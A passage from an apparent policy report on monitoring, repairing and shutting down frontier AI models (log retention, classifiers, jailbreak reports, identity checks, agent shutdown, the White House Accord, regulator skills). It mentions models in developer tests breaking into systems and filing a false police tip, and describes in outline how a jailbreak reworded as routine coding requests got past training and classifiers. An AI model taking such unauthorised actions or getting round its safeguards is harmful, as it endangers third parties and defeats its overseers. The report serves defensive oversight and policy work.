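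The reviewers would need the skill to run the tests themselves and clearance to see secret evidence. CAISI is the obvious candidate, but Rasser says it has only about 30 staff. The Commerce Secretary can also dismiss its leaders, and he signed the order they would have been reviewing in June.

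## What it takes to monitor a running model and switch it off

A reviewer with the right skills could have tested Amazon's jailbreak on Fable 5 within days. To find out whether anyone had already used it against a real target, the reviewer would also have needed records of users' prompts and the model's responses.

### Logs and the 30-day rule

Developers call these records logs. Some of Anthropic's business customers had "zero data retention" agreements, under which the company did not store their prompts and answers. When Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers from both models for 30 days, including those that passed through cloud companies. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, this overrode existing zero-retention agreements. People with consumer accounts noticed no change because Anthropic already kept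 their conversations.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one will work. A system that checks each request without storing it can't connect the two-hundredth version to the earlier ones. With a month of logs, the developer can see 200 near-copies from the same account. It can also compare accounts, which is necessary to detect a spying or extortion campaign that uses several of them.

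By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. Amazon keeps the logs from Bedrock and Google keeps those from its own platform, so tracing an attacker who used several hosts could require searching several sets of records.

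Keeping logs for thirty days is long enough to catch a burst of suspicious requests, but Anthropic has taken longer than that to notice problems in its own tests. It found the April break-ins after about three months and the false Philadelphia police tip after more than two. The company still had the transcripts of those test runs. If a customer's software had done something similar through Fable 5 and no automated system had flagged it, the logs would have been deleted before anyone looked.

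In June, Anthropic still had complete logs and could have searched them for uses of Amazon's technique. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so Anthropic did not have to delete anything until 9 July. The search would have been difficult because the technique was to ask the model to "fix this code", and programmers routinely make similar requests.

The rule also made the models harder to sell. In its statement on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said the rule carried "real costs for us with customers". Willing reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026) that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because of the rule, and that Microsoft restricted its own internal use. A law firm that lets another company store a client's privileged documents may be breaching its duty to the client, even if very few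 people can read them.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise the company proposed in September. A customer can keep the logs in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software scans recent traffic for signs of stolen passwords and for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. It sends any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. OpenAI had announced a similar system in August, according to Willing.

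This arrangement works well against a rogue employee or a thief with a stolen password, since the customer wants to catch both, but not when the customer itself is misusing the model. A front company, for example, would receive the warnings about its own activity. Anthropic reduces that danger by choosing which customers are eligible.

Anthropic's *Covered Models* shows that 30-day retention is still the default for every Fable and Mythos model since June, including the 5.2 versions released in November, although Willing's headline suggests that Anthropic dropped the rule. Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with no retention for their own internal work. Classifiers still check their requests as they arrive, and Anthropic can withdraw the option. But the company can't look back over these customers' traffic, even though it said in June that it needed to.

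### Classifiers, outside reports and staff on call

Logs help a developer investigate what has already happened. To stop misuse during a conversation, Anthropic relies on classifiers and on training the model to refuse dangerous requests. It calls these measures, together with the later analysis of logs, "defence in depth".

Safeguards often fail together, so combining them stops fewer attacks than it would if they failed independently. With independent failures, three safeguards that each missed 10% of attacks would let only one attack in 1,000 past all three. When Amazon's researchers reworded their request, it got past both the model's training and the classifiers, presumably because it resembled ordinary programming.

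Anthropic says that it, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Amazon's finding still reached the White House two days after the launch. Outsiders keep finding gaps that a developer's chosen testers miss or consider unimportant, so it makes sense to give them somewhere to report what they find. Software companies have long offered rewards for reported flaws, partly to encourage finders to contact the company first. Anthropic's HackerOne programme applies the same idea to Fable 5's cyber jailbreaks.

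Someone then has to repeat each reported attack and judge how serious it is. Anthropic says that in the month before the launch it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards by moving people from other teams.

The round-the-clock team that Anthropic announced in June will also need the authority to act. An engineer who confirms a serious jailbreak at 3am should know whether she can tighten a classifier or block an account herself, and whom she must call before suspending the model. O'Brien and colleagues, whose 2023 framework drew on incident response in cybersecurity, recommended that developers set up dedicated teams and plan for such decisions in advance. If only the chief executive can decide, the response has to wait until someone reaches him. Anthropic and the administration still disagree about how long that took on 12 June.

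### Repairing a safeguard while the model runs

A developer can fix most jailbreaks without taking the model offline. Anthropic's repair in June did not require a shutdown, but the export controls kept Fable 5 offline while engineers worked on the fix.

In effect, a classifier scores each request by how dangerous it looks and blocks those above a set threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests. The probably harmless requests above the threshold form the safety margin. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate users. Anthropic says that Amazon's technique got only requests in this margin past the classifier, and that the model did routine defensive work in response.

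Anthropic trained an improved classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report rather than widen the margin again, which would have blocked more harmless work of every kind. Engineers usually collect many variations of an attack, along with ordinary requests that resemble it, and train the classifier to tell them apart. They then measure its mistakes on examples left out of the training.

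The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique over 99% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure how often it blocks innocent users. Because attacks are rare, even an accurate classifier can block far more harmless requests than attacks. Suppose people send 10 million coding requests in a day, and 1,000 of them are attacks. A classifier that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of other requests would stop 990 attacks and about 100,000 harmless requests, so fewer than one in 100 blocked requests would be an attack. Raising the catch rate to 99.9% would stop nine more attacks, while halving the false-alarm rate would spare about 50,000 harmless requests.

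Anthropic admitted that the new classifier raised more false alarms, but it did not say how many more. When the classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. A programmer whose question about an ordinary bug is blocked by mistake therefore gets a somewhat weaker answer rather than none.

An attacker whose request is rerouted also gets Opus 4.8's answer, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards refuse the request. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws as Fable 5 and write the same exploit, so rerouting does little to keep Amazon's results from an attacker. Rerouting is meant to withhold the capabilities that Fable 5 has and Opus 4.8 lacks. The repair was therefore worth the extra false alarms only if Amazon's technique might have unlocked some of those capabilities on harder targets.

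### Restricting only some users

To follow the June order exactly, Anthropic would have needed to know its users' nationalities, which it could not determine from their email and IP addresses.

The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* describes identity checks that Anthropic has since introduced for some consumer accounts. The user submits a passport, driving licence or other official ID, and then a selfie. Software from an outside company, Persona, measures the face in the selfie and compares it with the ID. Anthropic said the checks were for a small number of users it had flagged for possible violations but not banned, and were meant to give them a way to appeal.

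This check would not have been enough to comply with the Commerce Department's order. A driving licence usually shows who someone is but not their citizenship. A passport shows citizenship, but the order exempted lawful permanent residents. An Indian engineer in Seattle with a green card could therefore use Fable 5, but an Indian colleague on a work visa could not. To tell them apart, Anthropic would have had to check their immigration papers and track any changes.

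The company could not have checked its users' documents in an evening. If 50 million people wanted to keep using the model and software failed to read 1% of their documents, staff would have had to check 500,000 cases by hand. At five minutes each, that would take about 42,000 hours, or roughly 20 people working full time for a year.

Business accounts are even harder to check. Anthropic deals with the company whose software calls the API, but the software's user may be an employee, a contractor or the company's own customer. Sometimes an automated agent sends the request, so there is no person to check. Greenberg Traurig warned that export rules could also cover foreign staff who use a restricted model through internal tools. A developer would probably have to ask each business to check its own users and certify the result.

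HSF Kramer noted that Anthropic had updated its privacy policy to cover citizenship and nationality data, and presumed this was to comply with the order. An Anthropic spokesperson told TechCrunch that the identity checks were "unrelated to the Fable or Mythos rollout", according to The Next Web. The dates mostly support Anthropic, which published the new policy on 8 June, four days before the order, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. The policy also does not apply to business customers, the technology news site Techzine reported, so it would have been a poor way to comply.

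Anthropic does not appear to have announced a system for checking every user's nationality, and there are good reasons not to build one. It would hold millions of passports and face scans, which would attract thieves. It could also create legal trouble in states such as Illinois, where collecting face measurements without proper consent carries penalties of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation.

Approving known organisations is more practical. When Lutnick restored some access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, he named the organisations that could use it and included their foreign employees. Anthropic could follow that order without checking users' nationalities. A developer could vet hospitals, banks and security firms before the next emergency, then keep them connected while cutting off everyone else. For this to work, the government's order would have to restrict access by organisation rather than nationality.

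### Shutting a model down

Cutting off all users is simpler than cutting off selected ones, but a developer can still do it badly. O'Brien and colleagues divide incident response into preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery. Their advice on preparation includes getting customers to agree in advance that the developer may restrict or withdraw a model.

When an order arrives, the developer should first check that it is real. Someone could forge a letter to disable a rival's product or a hospital's software, so the developer should call the department on a number it already has. Verification was easy in June because Lutnick had warned Amodei that the letter was coming. Lawyers also need to determine which versions of the model the order covers, whether the company's own engineers can keep running it, and how soon the order takes effect.

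Engineers then close each route to the model, including the apps, the API, coding tools and internal test systems. They also have to look for aliases, which are general labels that the developer can point at whichever model is newest. Customers' software often uses an alias instead of the model's name, so a search for "Fable 5" can miss it. Greenberg Traurig told companies affected by the June order to check their aliases, routing rules and fallback settings, and to ask whether any supplier could still be sending their requests to a suspended model.

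The developer should notify cloud hosts at the same time, through a contact who is on duty and has the authority to act. AWS notified customers about four hours after the Commerce letter, which was fairly quick for a Friday evening but would be slow during an attack. Once the hosts have switched off the model, the developer should send a test request through every route to confirm that each one fails.

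Customers also need a fallback. Anthropic's other models stayed online in June, so Opus 4.8 was the obvious substitute. Automatic switching keeps software running, but a company may have tested its product only with Fable 5. Greenberg Traurig advised customers to check their contracts, data-handling rules and industry regulations before sending work to another model. A shop could let its chatbot switch at once and fix any problems later. A hospital that has approved only Fable 5 for sorting referral letters should get a clear error message, so that staff know to sort the letters themselves. The developer could let each customer choose in advance between automatic switching and an error message.

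Agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, are harder to switch off safely. Willing reported that Fable 5.1 can take on coding projects lasting several days. An agent might, for example, be moving a company's customer records to a new database and deleting each old record after copying it. If the model stops halfway, each database will hold half the records, and the company may not know which step the agent had reached.

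An agent that regularly saves its progress can stop at a safe point, and another model or a person can continue the work. Reaching a safe point may take several minutes, but the June order took effect immediately. A regulator could allow, say, 30 minutes for tasks already running, but require the developer to immediately stop any agent that is itself causing harm.

The developer also needs to stop its normal deletion of logs. If the government suspended a model that had been on sale for months, and the suspension lasted 18 days as in June, a 30-day limit would leave only the logs from the 12 days before the suspension by the time it ended. Anthropic can keep data for longer when the law requires it, so the order should tell the developer to preserve its logs. The developer should also save an exact copy of the model and its classifiers, or nobody will be able to check later whether the reported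 technique worked. Greenberg Traurig suggested that customers record when they lost access and which model they used instead.

Before the model returns to service, testers should try the original attack and reworded versions of it. They should also run a large batch of ordinary tasks, because a fix that blocks every attack may also block too many legitimate requests. The developer can then restore access for a small share of users and watch the logs before restoring it for everyone.

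In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the largest and most expensive models to be able to stop training and shut down every copy under their control. They would have needed this ability before training began. They would also have had to write down when they would use it and consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies renting out very large computing clusters would have had to be able to cut off a customer. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost without considering whether people used them in risky settings. SB 53, the narrower law he signed a year later, doesn't require developers to be able to shut down their models.

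SB 1047 would have made little difference in June, because Anthropic could already take both models offline within about five hours. The bill's requirement to consider critical infrastructure would have been the most useful part, but it applied to developers, not government officials.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and an internal team to make sure the controls work. An independent outside auditor should assess the controls, and a committee of independent board members should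 oversee the whole arrangement.

The accord set no deadlines at first. On 3 December, the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for the controls in place by 31 January 2027, and to "aim" to convene the board committee by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

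These commitments are voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In October, the White House's AI task force also told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

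The companies must hire auditors a month before they need to have standards for the auditors to apply. An auditor could help write the standards, but would then be partly judging its own work. Each company also sets its own standards, so two companies could pass their audits by meeting very different requirements.

The companies promised controls "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That promise clearly covers incidents like the break-ins during Anthropic's tests, but less clearly covers a user who gets a model to write an exploit. The accord mentions cybersecurity risks more generally, so a company could choose to include jailbreaks in its standards.

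None of the four layers specifically requires developers to rehearse a shutdown or prepare a fallback for customers. Anthropic would need help from Amazon and Microsoft, which both host Claude, to take a model fully offline, but neither company signed. Companies could easily add a rehearsal with their cloud hosts to the January standards.

### What a regulator needs

A regulator has to understand this work well enough to judge an audit and, when necessary, repeat parts of it. US officials have not made clear who will do that. The president's June order assigned the design of the tests to the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency. It gave no role to CAISI, which had been testing models since the Biden administration, according to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026).

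In early August, the White House said that the voluntary framework for evaluating models was complete. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Some secrecy about the tests is reasonable, but the public needs a way to tell whether the testers are competent.

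A regulator would need different access and skills for each of its main tasks.

| Question | Access | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Can attackers get past the safeguards? | The model with its safeguards on and off | Security research, including the ability to tell a routine patch from a dangerous exploit |
| Has anyone misused the model? | Searches of the logs | Data analysis and investigation |
| Does the repair work? | The new classifier and a sample of ordinary requests | Statistics and software engineering |
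| Can the developer switch the model off? | The shutdown plan, contracts with cloud hosts and a rehearsal | Experience of running large online services |

Statistics matter most when testers check a repair. If they try 300 randomly chosen versions of an attack and all of them fail, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such attacks would succeed. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 0.1% would succeed, they would need about 3,000 attempts, all unsuccessful. These results apply only to attacks like the ones tested, so the regulator should write some of the attacks itself and keep them from the developer until the test.

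Searching logs requires more care because they contain private conversations. The regulator could write a search, watch the developer run it, and see only the number of matches and the few conversations that look dangerous. If a customer keeps its own logs under Anthropic's new system, the regulator may have to ask that customer for them separately. Government evaluators inside the companies, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, could do these searches more quickly.

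A regulator can judge a shutdown plan best by watching the developer use it. Developers regularly retire old models, and a regulator could use one of these retirements as a drill. After customers had received the usual notice and moved their work, the developer would order the cloud hosts, at an unannounced hour, to shut the model down. The regulator would time how long each host took to comply and check whether any requests still reached the model.
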